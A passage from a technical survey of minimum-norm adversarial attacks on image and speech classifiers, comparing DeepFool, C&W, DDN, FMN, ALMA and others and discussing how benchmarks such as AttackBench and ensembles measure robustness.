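*SmoothFool*, by Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, applies the same approach to perturbations that must vary gradually across the image. It runs DeepFool to reach a boundary point x_B, then blurs the normal w at that point to get w̃. The step r = (w·(x_B − x)/(w·w̃)) w̃ reaches the linearised boundary in the blurred direction. Ordinary clipping would create sharp edges, so SmoothFool spreads each correction over neighbouring pixels, and it repeats the procedure until the label changes. Blurring turns the step away from the normal and lengthens it, so the step can leave the region where the boundary is nearly flat. With a blur width of two pixels, SmoothFool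 fooled six networks on more than 99.9% of images. Dabouei and colleagues describe its perturbations as 1.8 times as long as DeepFool's, but their table gives ratios from 1.5 on MNIST to about 8 on CIFAR-10. These lengths include what smoothing adds, so they do not estimate the ordinary distance to the boundary. Cinà and colleagues do not include SmoothFool in their benchmark.

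## Minimum-norm attacks that do not assume a flat boundary

DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB all use gradients to compute how far away the decision boundary would be if it were flat. An attack can instead use the gradient only to choose a direction. It takes hundreds of small steps, computes a new gradient after each one, and keeps the shortest perturbation that changed the label. Each gradient still gives a linear approximation, but the approximation only has to be accurate over a short distance.

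Let m(x) be the largest of the margin functions f′ₖ(x), so that m is positive once a rival class has overtaken the original. The problem is then

minimise ‖r‖ subject to m(x₀ + r) > 0 and every pixel value of x₀ + r between 0 and 1

Clipping enforces the pixel limits, and shrinking the perturbation r enforces a limit on its length. No equally simple operation moves a point to the nearest place with a different label. Attacks instead penalise the original label, adjust a limit on the length of r, or adjust the weight of the penalty as they run.

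### A penalty with a fixed weight

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the label constraint into a penalty with weight λ. Their attack, C&W, aims at one chosen class at a time. The version for any rival class minimises

‖r‖² + λ·max(−m(x₀ + r), 0)

The second term pushes the input towards the boundary and vanishes once the label has changed. The first term pulls the input back towards x₀.

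The right weight λ depends on the input. Suppose the margin is linear, with value −a at the input and a gradient of length g. The objective is then smallest when the perturbation has length λg/2, as long as this is less than the distance to the boundary, a/g. The attack therefore reaches the boundary only if λ is at least 2a/g². For a = 5, this threshold is 10 if g = 1, but 0.1 if g = 10. In the ellipse example, λ must be at least 0.40. With λ = 0.3, the attack converges to (1.081, 0.714), which still has the original label.

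In these examples, a larger weight leaves the minimum on the boundary, but the attack can still end at a boundary point farther away than necessary. This happens because the first steps reduce the penalty as fast as possible, regardless of distance. On MNIST, C&W rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1. With weights above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest weight that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each.

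They also compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Penalties based on probabilities can fail because softmax saturates. One such penalty had an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 1/2 at the closest adversarial example, so no single weight worked along the whole path. Saturation also made DeepFool overshoot in the sigmoid example.

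They measured the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its perturbed version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. This suggests that finding the right direction is often harder than judging the distance along it.

### An adjustable budget

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, avoid the penalty weight altogether. Their attack, DDN, keeps a budget ε for the length of the perturbation and repeats three steps:

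1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which points towards a lower probability for the original class. Scale it to length α and add it to r.
2. If the point before this move already had a different label, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale r to length ε and clip the pixel values.

DDN starts with a budget of ε = 1 and with γ = 0.05, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. Suppose the direction is already right and the boundary is 0.8 away. The budget then goes through 1.05, 0.998, 0.948, 0.900, 0.855, 0.812 and 0.772. Since 0.772 is too short to reach the boundary, the budget rises to 0.810. From then on failures and successes alternate, and each success is 0.25% shorter than the one before, because (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ². The shortest success has length 0.8004.

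Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. Their attack, FMN, follows the gradient of the logit margin m instead of the cross-entropy. It shortens r when r exceeds the budget but never stretches it. The budget follows these rules:

- Before the first success, ε = ‖r‖ + |m|/‖∇m‖_q, where q is the dual norm from Hölder's inequality.
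- After a later failure, ε grows by the factor 1 + γ.
- After a success, ε shrinks by the factor 1 − γ, or to the length of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The function (y − 1)eˣ shows how this corrects the direction. The true distance from the origin to the boundary is 1, but DeepFool's perturbation had length 1.25. The trace below keeps α at 0.5 and γ at 0.1 for simplicity, although FMN reduces both during a run.

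| Step | Budget | End point | Length | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | (−0.354, 0.354) | 0.500 | Original |
| 2 | 1.043 | (−0.625, 0.773) | 0.994 | Original |
| 3 | 1.215 | (−0.612, 1.050) | 1.215 | Changed |
| 4 | 1.094 | (−0.388, 1.023) | 1.094 | Changed |
| 5 | 0.984 | (−0.236, 0.956) | 0.984 | Original |
| 6 | 1.083 | (−0.189, 1.066) | 1.083 | Changed |
| 7 | 0.975 | (−0.097, 0.970) | 0.975 | Original |
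| 8 | 1.072 | (−0.081, 1.069) | 1.072 | Changed |

Shrinking r also shrinks its sideways part, and the next gradient step restores the length almost entirely along the normal. After eight steps, the sideways part has fallen from 0.625 to 0.081. A line search along the last perturbation would find the boundary at a length of 1.003.

Small steps also help where SuperDeepFool failed to converge. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance d and the boundary bends away from the input with curvature c. One step of length α, followed by rescaling, multiplies a small sideways offset by about

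(1 − αc)/(1 + α/d)

For very long steps, this factor approaches −cd, its value for SuperDeepFool's projection. In the earlier example with c = 20 and d = 0.09, that value was −1.8, so the offset grew. The offset shrinks when α is below 0.225, and DDN's steps become much shorter than that before the run ends.

#### Where linearisation remains

FMN's first budget rule contains DeepFool's distance formula. In the trace, the first budget of 0.707 is exactly the length of DeepFool's first step. FMN depends less on this estimate than DeepFool does. If the estimate is too large, FMN cuts the budget to the length of its first successful perturbation and keeps searching, whereas DeepFool stops at its first success and returns the long perturbation. FMN can also start without the estimate. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite budget, which leaves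 the early steps unrestricted.

APGDmin (Scionis et al., 2026) adapts auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. It also sets its first budget from a linear estimate, then shrinks and expands the budget much as FMN does, changing the step size in proportion. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and restart from the best perturbation so far.

### Weights that change during the run

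Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, return to the penalty but adjust its weight within a single run. Their attack, ALMA, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty P(d), where d is the amount by which the original class's logit exceeds the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This division makes d independent of the scale of the logits.

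The slope of P at d = 0 is the multiplier μ, which plays the part of C&W's weight. At every iteration, ALMA computes the slope μ̂ at the current d and sets

μ ← 0.9μ + 0.1μ̂

The multiplier μ rises while the input keeps its original label and falls once the label has changed. ALMA updates μ at every iteration, because nearly finishing the minimisation of the objective before each update, as a standard augmented Lagrangian method does, would be slow. These frequent updates make μ spike, and the moving average smooths the spikes. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also makes the whole penalty steeper if it has found no successful perturbation and d has stopped improving.

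Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the trade-off as a game between two players. One player changes r to minimise

λ₁‖r‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the other sets the weights, which add up to 1. The second player raises λ₂ while the label is unchanged and lowers it after a success. This player uses the label itself, while the first needs the smooth logarithmic term to have a gradient. The players optimise different functions, so the theory behind the method promises only a weak form of equilibrium and not the nearest boundary point.

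The basic attack, PDGD, takes ordinary gradient steps and suits the L2 norm. The L1 and L∞ norms have corners where the gradient jumps, and the L0 norm has no useful gradient. For these norms, PDPGD takes a gradient step on the logarithmic term alone, then applies a formula that shrinks the perturbation r according to the norm. In L1, the formula moves every value of r towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, (0.5, −0.2, 0.05) becomes (0.4, −0.1, 0). Small changes disappear, so the perturbation becomes sparse.

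### Settings and cost

DeepFool has almost nothing to tune and stops by itself. The gradient-based attacks require setting the number of iterations and the step size, and the starting point can also affect the result.

| Attack | Iterations in published tests | Starting point | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 20 rounds of 10,000 | The input or random points near it | Learning rate, search range for λ |
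| DDN | 100 to 1,000 | The input | First budget, γ, step size |
| FMN | 100 to 1,000 | The input or an image of another class | γ, step size |
| ALMA | 100 or 1,000 | The input | Step size, first multiplier, steepness of the penalty |
| PDGD, PDPGD | 500 | Random points near the input | Learning rates, first weights |

When FMN starts from an image of another class, it first runs a ten-step binary search to get close to the boundary. In a comparison by Cinà and colleagues, nearly all the best attacks normalised the gradient, so the length of a step did not depend on the steepness of the loss. None of the attacks that ranked first kept a fixed step size.

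Each iteration of DDN or FMN takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes, whereas DeepFool needs a gradient for every class it considers. C&W is slow because it takes many iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it ran for more than 35 hours, while 100 iterations of DDN took about ten minutes. C&W needed so many iterations partly because its best weight on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

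The table gives median perturbation lengths from the DDN paper, with 1,000 iterations for DDN and nine rounds of up to 10,000 for C&W.

| Network | DeepFool | C&W | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.132 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 0.127 | 0.137 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.958 | 0.605 | 0.588 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.266 | 0.398 | 0.319 |

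On the normally trained WRN-28-10, DeepFool's distances give a robust accuracy of 38.3% at an L2 budget of 0.5, while DDN's give 0.1%. An evaluator who used only DeepFool would conclude that this undefended network was considerably robust.

DeepFool has the smallest median perturbation on ImageNet, but the comparison is uneven because DDN rounded pixel values to 256 levels at every iteration, and the paper describes this rounding only for DDN. If a perturbation of length 0.266 were spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception image, each value would change by about 0.0005. Rounding erases any change below 0.002, so DDN's task was harder.

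### When the iterations run out

An attack with a fixed number of iterations can stop before it has found any successful perturbation. For example, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that FMN's fooling rate on the MNIST network trained for verifiable robustness was 89% with 1,000 iterations but 68% with 100. An evaluator who counted the failures as robust images would overestimate the network's robustness.

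C&W did far worse on this network, fooling it on less than 5% of the images despite computing 90,000 gradients. DeepFool computed only 43 gradients and fooled the network on 93% of the images, more than FMN did, but its median perturbation was about four times as long as FMN's.

Results on other networks are a poor guide to how many iterations an attack needs. Pintor and colleagues counted the forward passes each attack needed to bring its median L2 perturbation within 10% of the value it reached after 1,000 passes. FMN needed 28, 23 and 7 passes on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On an MNIST network with verifiable training, FMN needed 190 and DDN needed 474.

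They suspect that such networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the inputs. Flat regions could also explain why DeepFool fooled the MNIST network more often than FMN did. DeepFool divides by the gradient's norm, so a tiny gradient produces a very long step that can carry the input out of the flat region, while FMN's steps have a preset length.

The settings matter more on these networks too. When Pintor and colleagues chose the best of several FMN runs for each image, the median distance on their verifiable MNIST network was 0.94, but it rose to 1.56 when they used one setting for all images. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the same change raised the median only from 0.61 to 0.67. A simple check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the fooling rate or the distances change.

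More iterations do not help if the attack is moving towards the wrong class. In the earlier example with rivals B and C, FMN follows only the leading rival, so it converges to B's boundary at a distance of 1, although C's is 0.781 away. DDN happens to do better here. Its cross-entropy gradient includes every rival, and with the default settings it crosses into class C at its fourth step. Running an attack separately towards each likely class is more reliable, and Scionis and colleagues include such targeted runs in their pool.

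## Judging how close a perturbation is to the minimum

The length of a successful perturbation is only an upper bound on the true distance, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is also an upper bound. In the max-pooling tests, DeepFool's perturbations were longer than necessary, which distorted a comparison between networks.

The same can happen when comparing groups of inputs to one network. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) makes such a comparison using DeepFool and C&W distances. For each group, it computes the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a measured distance above a threshold τ. Suppose all inputs in two groups are 0.5 from the boundary, but the attack's perturbations are 10% too long in one group and 60% too long in the other. The measured distances are then 0.55 and 0.80. At τ = 0.6, the second group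 appears entirely robust and the first not at all, even though their true distances are equal.

Such errors also affect standard evaluations. Scionis and colleagues tested one defended ImageNet network on 1,000 images with an L2 budget of 3. Its robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack but 15.5% under their largest ensemble, so at least 48 images that were counted as robust under AutoAttack have a successful perturbation within the budget.

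### Exact distances for small networks

A verification program can find the minimal distance for a small ReLU network and prove that it is minimal. The network is linear over any set of inputs for which the same ReLUs output zero, so standard methods can check whether any input in that set has a different label. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Although the program can rule out many patterns together, its running time can still grow extremely fast with n.

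*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a verifier called Reluplex to find minimal perturbations. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the method starts from a C&W perturbation and runs a binary search over its size. For example, if C&W finds a perturbation of size 0.20, the verifier first checks all perturbations up to 0.10. If none changes the label, 0.10 is a proven lower bound. The verifier then checks up to 0.15, and if it returns a perturbation of size 0.14, the minimum size is between 0.10 and 0.14. Each further check at the midpoint at least halves this range.

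The method covers the L1 and L∞ norms. Linear constraints can describe the set of perturbations within a given L1 or L∞ size because the set has flat sides, whereas the corresponding L2 set is a round ball.

On a small MNIST network, C&W's perturbations were within 12% of the minimum. An attack's error is rarely measured against the true distance, but this result is weak evidence about DeepFool on larger networks. In the alignment tests, DeepFool's perturbations were much closer to the boundary's normal in LeNet than in ResNet-18, so small networks may be unusually easy. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the original exact verification method is too slow for large networks, though later work made exact verification more efficient.

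### Certified lower bounds

A certified lower bound is a distance within which the label provably cannot change. If the lower bound is 0.25 and an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.30, that perturbation is at most 20% longer than the minimum. With a lower bound of 0.05, it could be up to six times the minimum length. Lower bounds are usually easier to compute than exact distances but can be very loose. The second-order bounds discussed earlier are certified lower bounds, and they require a limit on the Hessian over a whole region.

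*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) bounds the size of the minimum perturbation from above and below by searching a grid of inputs. If D is the diagonal of a grid cell, every input is within D/2 of a grid point. Over that distance, the margin between two classes can change by at most (D/2)(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the two classes' scores change. If this bound is no more than the margin at every grid point, the search cannot miss a change of label between grid points. The size of the minimum perturbation then lies between d′ − D/2 and d′, where d′ is the distance from the original input to the nearest grid point with a different label.

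The guarantee is hard to use on images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the diagonal is about 55 times the grid spacing. An error of at most 0.01 would require a spacing of 0.00036, or about 2,800 levels for every value. The condition is also hard to satisfy close to the boundary, because grid points there have small margins.

### An error bound for a single gradient direction

*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) gives an error bound for a simpler search than DeepFool's. The search computes the gradient once, at the original input, and follows a straight line in that direction until it first crosses the boundary. With several classes, one version does this for each rival class and keeps the shortest perturbation.

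Let t be the length of this line and d the true distance. Since the line ends on the boundary, d ≤ t. Brau and colleagues prove that for inputs close enough to the boundary, d is also at least t/ρ, where ρ is between √2 and 2. For example, if ρ = 1.46 and t = 0.30, the true distance is between 0.205 and 0.30.

The proof combines two facts about the area around the nearest boundary point, p. First, if the input is close enough, its gradient makes an angle of at most θ with the normal at p. Second, the boundary near p stays within d·cos 2θ of the flat plane that touches it there. To be certain of crossing the boundary, the line therefore has to advance by at most d(1 + cos 2θ) along the normal. Its length is at most

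d(1 + cos 2θ)/cos θ = 2d cos θ

so ρ = 2 cos θ. An angle of 45° gives √2 but requires a flat boundary, while an angle near zero leaves more room for curvature and gives a factor near 2.

The theorem assumes that the margin function has derivatives of every order, that its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and that the boundary does not extend to infinity. ReLU networks violate the first assumption. Brau and colleagues argue that one can treat the network as an approximation of a smooth function and change that function outside the range of the data, which would satisfy the first and third assumptions.

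The bigger obstacle is knowing which inputs are close enough to the boundary for the bound to hold. Let G be the smallest gradient norm near the boundary and β the largest Hessian norm. For ρ = 1.46, the bound holds up to a distance of at least 0.135G/β from the boundary. If G and β were known, checking an input would be easy, because t < 0.135G/β implies d < 0.135G/β. But Brau and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to determine for general networks.

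For the standard CIFAR-10 network in the section on trained networks, the Hessian norm was about 74 times the gradient norm, so the radius 0.135G/β is roughly 0.0018, a fiftieth of the median distance of 0.09. The guaranteed radius is probably even smaller, because the ratio of 74 is for the original images, not the worst point near the boundary. The constant 0.135 is conservative, though. The gradient's direction can turn by at most β/G radians per unit of distance, and using this directly gives a radius of about 0.63G/β with ρ = 1.62, which is still only about a tenth of the median distance.

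#### Estimating the radius by experiment

Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the radius on four networks, including one trained on German traffic signs. They used a slow penalty method similar to C&W as a reference for the true distance. The estimated radius in the table is the smallest reference distance at which t was more than 1.46 times that distance. Units differ between datasets because of preprocessing.

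| Dataset | Average t | Average DeepFool length | Average reference distance | Estimated radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.65 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Traffic signs | 3.67 | 3.14 | 2.62 | 0.58 |

The estimated radius is less than half the average distance on every dataset, so the bound does not cover typical images. On CIFAR-10, the average t is more than twice the average reference distance, a ratio larger than the largest factor in the theorem. DeepFool's average perturbation is 20% to 47% longer than the reference.

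The reference distances that Brau and colleagues call the ground truth come from another attack, so they are only upper bounds on the true minimum distances. If they are too large, the ratio of t to the true distance is larger than it appears, and the estimated radius may be too large.

They also tested the estimate by running four attacks, including DeepFool and DDN, with perturbations limited to the estimated radius, t/1.46. No attack succeeded on MNIST or traffic signs, but attacks succeeded on one image in Fashion-MNIST and one in CIFAR-10. The estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that no adversarial perturbation exists within the radius.

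### Scoring attacks against a pool

For larger networks, Cinà and colleagues compare attacks with one another in AttackBench, a benchmark covering 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each implementation may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can make no further progress. The wrapper also saves the shortest successful perturbation, because some implementations return the last one instead of the shortest.

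The benchmark sets the same limit on passes for every attack, but some attacks use far fewer than others. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the original DeepFool code stopped after an average of 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while DDN used all 2,000. The benchmark therefore measures how accurate an attack can be within a generous limit, not how accurate it is per pass.

For each image, the attack frontier is the shortest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) had already combined attacks in this way. In one of its comparisons, one network did better at a budget of 0.3, but another would have done better at 0.35.

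#### Calculating the optimality index

AttackBench avoids choosing a budget by using the whole curve of robust accuracy. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero, and let c be the network's accuracy on unperturbed images. If A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier's curve, the attack's optimality index is

100 × (cε₀ − A)/(cε₀ − A*)

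An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 100, and an attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. For example, suppose a network classifies four images correctly and two attacks return these lengths:

| Image | Attack P | Attack Q | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Here c = 1 and ε₀ = 0.9. The area under a curve is the average of the four lengths, with any length above 0.9 counted as 0.9. This gives 0.425 for the frontier, 0.440 for P and 0.4675 for Q. P's score is 100 × (0.9 − 0.440)/(0.9 − 0.425) = 96.8, and Q's is 91.1.

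P's perturbation for image 4 is a third too long, but this doesn't lower P's score because the index doesn't count any excess beyond ε₀. A single image far from the boundary can also raise the scores. If image 4 were 9 from the boundary instead of 0.9, P would score 99.8 with the same error on image 2.

The score is therefore hard to convert into excess length. If the frontier distances are spread evenly between 0 and ε₀, an attack whose perturbations are all k times too long scores 100/k. By that rule, DeepFool's score of 67 on the undefended WRN-28-10 would mean its perturbations are 1.5 times too long. But in the SuperDeepFool tests, DeepFool's median perturbation length on the same architecture was 2.9 times the shortest median found. A few distant images could account for much of this difference.

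### How DeepFool and later attacks score

The table gives L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench. One of these networks obfuscates its gradients, and the table shows its scores separately because some attacks fail almost completely on it.

| Attack and implementation | Average of five | Obfuscated network | Average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 92.9 | 83.2 | 95.3 |
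| Auto-PGD, original code | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| PDGD, Adversarial Library | 91.7 | 84.0 | 93.7 |
| FMN, Adversarial Library | 90.8 | 81.2 | 93.2 |
| C&W, Adversarial Library | 81.8 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| ALMA, Adversarial Library | 76.0 | 37.6 | 85.7 |
| FAB, Adversarial Library | 75.4 | 1.2 | 94.0 |
| DeepFool, original code | 40.7 | 1.2 | 50.6 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 40.6 | 0.9 | 50.5 |
| DeepFool, ART | 32.3 | 0.8 | 40.2 |

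DeepFool scores far below the other attacks even when the obfuscated network is excluded. The original code and Foolbox's version score almost the same, so the low scores come mainly from the algorithm rather than a faulty implementation.

The average can hide an attack's strengths. FAB's failure on the obfuscated network, described earlier, lowers its average by almost 19 points. No other attack scored higher than ALMA on the undefended network, where it scored 98.9, or on one with strong adversarial training, where it scored 98.4.

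#### Implementation faults

The version of DeepFool in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another attack library, scored lower than the original and used far more computation. It reached the 2,000-pass limit on three of the five networks, and its average success rate was 84.9%. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the difference. They found a bug in a different library, TorchAttacks, whose DeepFool code crashes on a batch if any image's label equals the number of classes.

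Other attacks also depend heavily on their implementation. ART's version of auto-PGD starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts use up the passes before the attack can try smaller budgets, and its L1 score on CIFAR-10 is 25.6 instead of 90.9. On ImageNet, the original auto-PGD code scored 36.2 in the L2 norm, compared with 95.9 for the Adversarial Library's version, which uses a different loss by default.

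The Adversarial Library's two versions of DDN scored 98.0 and 82.4 on the same network. The better one has the suffix "NQ", which probably means it does not round pixel values. A low score for one implementation is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm unless other implementations also score low, as they do for DeepFool.

### Ensembles compared with AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs two versions of auto-PGD, then FAB, then Square, a random search that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget per norm. AutoAttack does not return minimal distances, so a single run gives only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

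Scionis and colleagues built their alternative from ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, choosing the ensembles on 17 and testing them on the other 13. For the L2 norm, the pool of attacks contained ALMA, DDN, FMN, PDGD and APGDmin. It also included versions aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for some attacks, five random restarts.

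The best single attack was not necessarily useful in an ensemble. The L2 ensemble with 12,000 passes uses 6,100 for PDGD, 3,000 for ALMA and 2,900 for APGDmin. It leaves out DDN, although DDN ranked first for L2 in AttackBench. An attack improves an ensemble only on images where it finds shorter perturbations than the other members do.

The next table shows how many held-out networks the 12,000-pass ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on, first by the optimality index and then by robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget.

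| Norm | Optimality index | Robust accuracy at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

In the L2 norm, the ensemble's average index was 99.6, compared with 97.1 for AutoAttack. The ensemble scored higher on every network except one trained to resist sparse perturbations, where it scored 99.95 and AutoAttack scored 99.99. An L2 ensemble with 4,000 passes also matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks.

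Part of the difference in the index may come from how Scionis and colleagues scored AutoAttack. They ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which makes its score too low wherever the true curve falls below those lines. The comparison at a single budget avoids this problem, and there the L2 ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. Its advantage in the L2 norm is therefore real, while AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the usual L∞ budget.

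Scionis and colleagues also rank the networks by the area under the whole curve. They construct a defence frontier from the largest distance that any compared network achieves for each image. A network's defence index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 58.9% and another 70.3%. The first still had a slightly higher defence index, 60.4 against 59.5, because it loses robustness more slowly at larger budgets.

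### Why a high score does not prove optimality

A pool with only one attack gives that attack a score of 100, however poor it is. A larger pool makes the frontier more credible, but a new attack can still lower it. Suppose a third attack in the four-image example finds perturbations of length 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.80. These lengths become the new frontier, and P's score falls from 96.8 to 88.0 even though its perturbations have not changed.

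Adding more attacks to the pool helps little if they all share a weakness. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that their pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. On such a network, every attack could find perturbations of similar length and score close to 100 while much shorter ones exist. Including attacks that do not use gradients would reduce this risk, but proving that the shortest known perturbation is minimal requires a lower bound equal to its length.

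This also limits a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues suggest for testing new defences. They run the 4,000-pass ensemble on the new network and compare the resulting curve with an established network's 12,000-pass curve. If the new network's curve is lower everywhere, they reject the network, because more passes can only lower its curve further. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack could bring it below the new network's curve.

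Neither benchmark shows where SuperDeepFool ranks, because AttackBench did not score it and Scionis and colleagues included no attack from the DeepFool family. Their framework can add an attack without rerunning the others, so running SuperDeepFool on the same 30 networks would show how often it finds a shorter perturbation than the current L2 frontier.

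## What carries over to speech, text and other signals

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, but nothing in DeepFool's formula refers to pixels. Researchers have also applied it to recorded speech, written text and the messages that pass between the control units of a car. The linear step requires:

- inputs that can change by any small amount
- gradients that are neither missing nor misleading
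- a list of rival classes short enough to compute a margin function for each
- a norm in which a smaller number means a smaller change in practice

| Task | Inputs | Gradients | Margins | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying speech | Continuous | Available | One per rival class | Only loosely related to audibility |
| Transcribing speech | Continuous | Available through a sequence loss | Far too many to list | Only loosely related to audibility |
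| Classifying text | Separate words | Available for word vectors, not for words | One per rival class | No natural length for a change of word |
| Monitoring a vehicle network | Numbers, some limited to a few values | Available, but can vanish or explode | One | Mixes physical units |

Having many classes is mainly a computational problem for DeepFool. The documentation in THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool*, part of an attack library, restricts the attack to tasks with few classes because it requires the gradients of all the logits. Implementations that consider only the top-scoring classes avoid this restriction but can miss the nearest class.

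### Emotion in recorded speech

In *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) ran DeepFool and six other attacks on networks that distinguish five emotions. They trained separate networks on actors' recordings in German (EmoDB), Italian (EMOVO) and English (RAVDESS). Each network combines convolutional layers with an LSTM, a recurrent layer that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

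The attacks changed log-Mel spectrograms rather than the sound itself. Each spectrogram is a grid of the energy in 128 frequency bands at 261 moments, on a logarithmic scale. Facchinetti and colleagues standardised the values to a standard deviation of about 1. The last three columns below show the average absolute change to a spectrogram value. BIM, the basic iterative method, is a fixed-budget attack that repeats small fast-gradient steps, here with a limit of 0.25 on the change to any value. C&W is the L∞ version.

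| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after DeepFool | Change, DeepFool | Change, BIM | Change, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB (German) | 90.9% | 6.1% | 1.894 | 0.159 | 0.053 |
| EMOVO (Italian) | 87.2% | 8.6% | 1.105 | 0.153 | 0.035 |
| RAVDESS (English) | 91.1% | 5.2% | 1.327 | 0.147 | 0.027 |

DeepFool nearly always changed the label, but its perturbations were far from minimal, moving the average spectrogram value by more than a standard deviation. BIM reduced accuracy about as much without changing any value by more than 0.25. The L2 length of a perturbation is at least m√n if it changes n values by m on average, and at most 0.25√n if it changes none of them by more than 0.25. DeepFool's average perturbation was therefore at least 1.894/0.25 = 7.6 times as long as BIM's on EmoDB, 4.4 times on EMOVO and 5.3 times on RAVDESS, although DeepFool is the one designed to minimise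 L2 length.

Almost all of this length comes from the first step. In Facchinetti and colleagues' tests on EmoDB, the average change was 1.895 with one step allowed and 1.894 with five. One step already lowered accuracy to 11.8%. They set the final overshoot to 0.00001, which is too small to explain the excess.

A likely cause is that DeepFool linearised probabilities instead of logits. The networks end in a softmax layer, and the attack code came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to a changelog hosted by Safety CLI, this library computes gradients at the model's output without modifying it. In the two-class sigmoid example, DeepFool took a step of 74 to reach a boundary 5 away. At about 98% confidence, the same calculation gives a step 7.6 times too long. The networks may well have been that confident, because the test sets were drawn from the augmented data and can include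 stretched or pitch-shifted copies of training clips.

The LSTM is another possible cause, since its internal gates also saturate and can make gradients very small. Rerunning DeepFool on the logits would distinguish between the two explanations. Facchinetti and colleagues do not give a cause.

DeepFool may have succeeded even on the 5% to 9% of clips that the networks classified correctly after the attack. It moves an input away from the label the network gives it, whether that label is right or wrong, so a clip that was misclassified before the attack can end up in its correct class. Each network misclassified more clips before the attack than it classified correctly afterwards, so these reversals could account for all of the remaining accuracy.

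The error also affects comparisons between groups of speakers. On RAVDESS, DeepFool's average change was 14% larger for women than for men, while C&W's was 14% smaller for women. The two attacks minimise different norms, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, we cannot tell from perturbations this far from minimal which group's clips are closer to the boundary.

DeepFool may be more reliable at choosing the class. Vadillo and colleagues ran it alongside the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and C&W on spoken commands, and noted that different attacks can lead to similar distributions of wrong classes. This fits their gap searches, which rarely found a different class within the length of DeepFool's step.

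### Speaker recognition from the waveform

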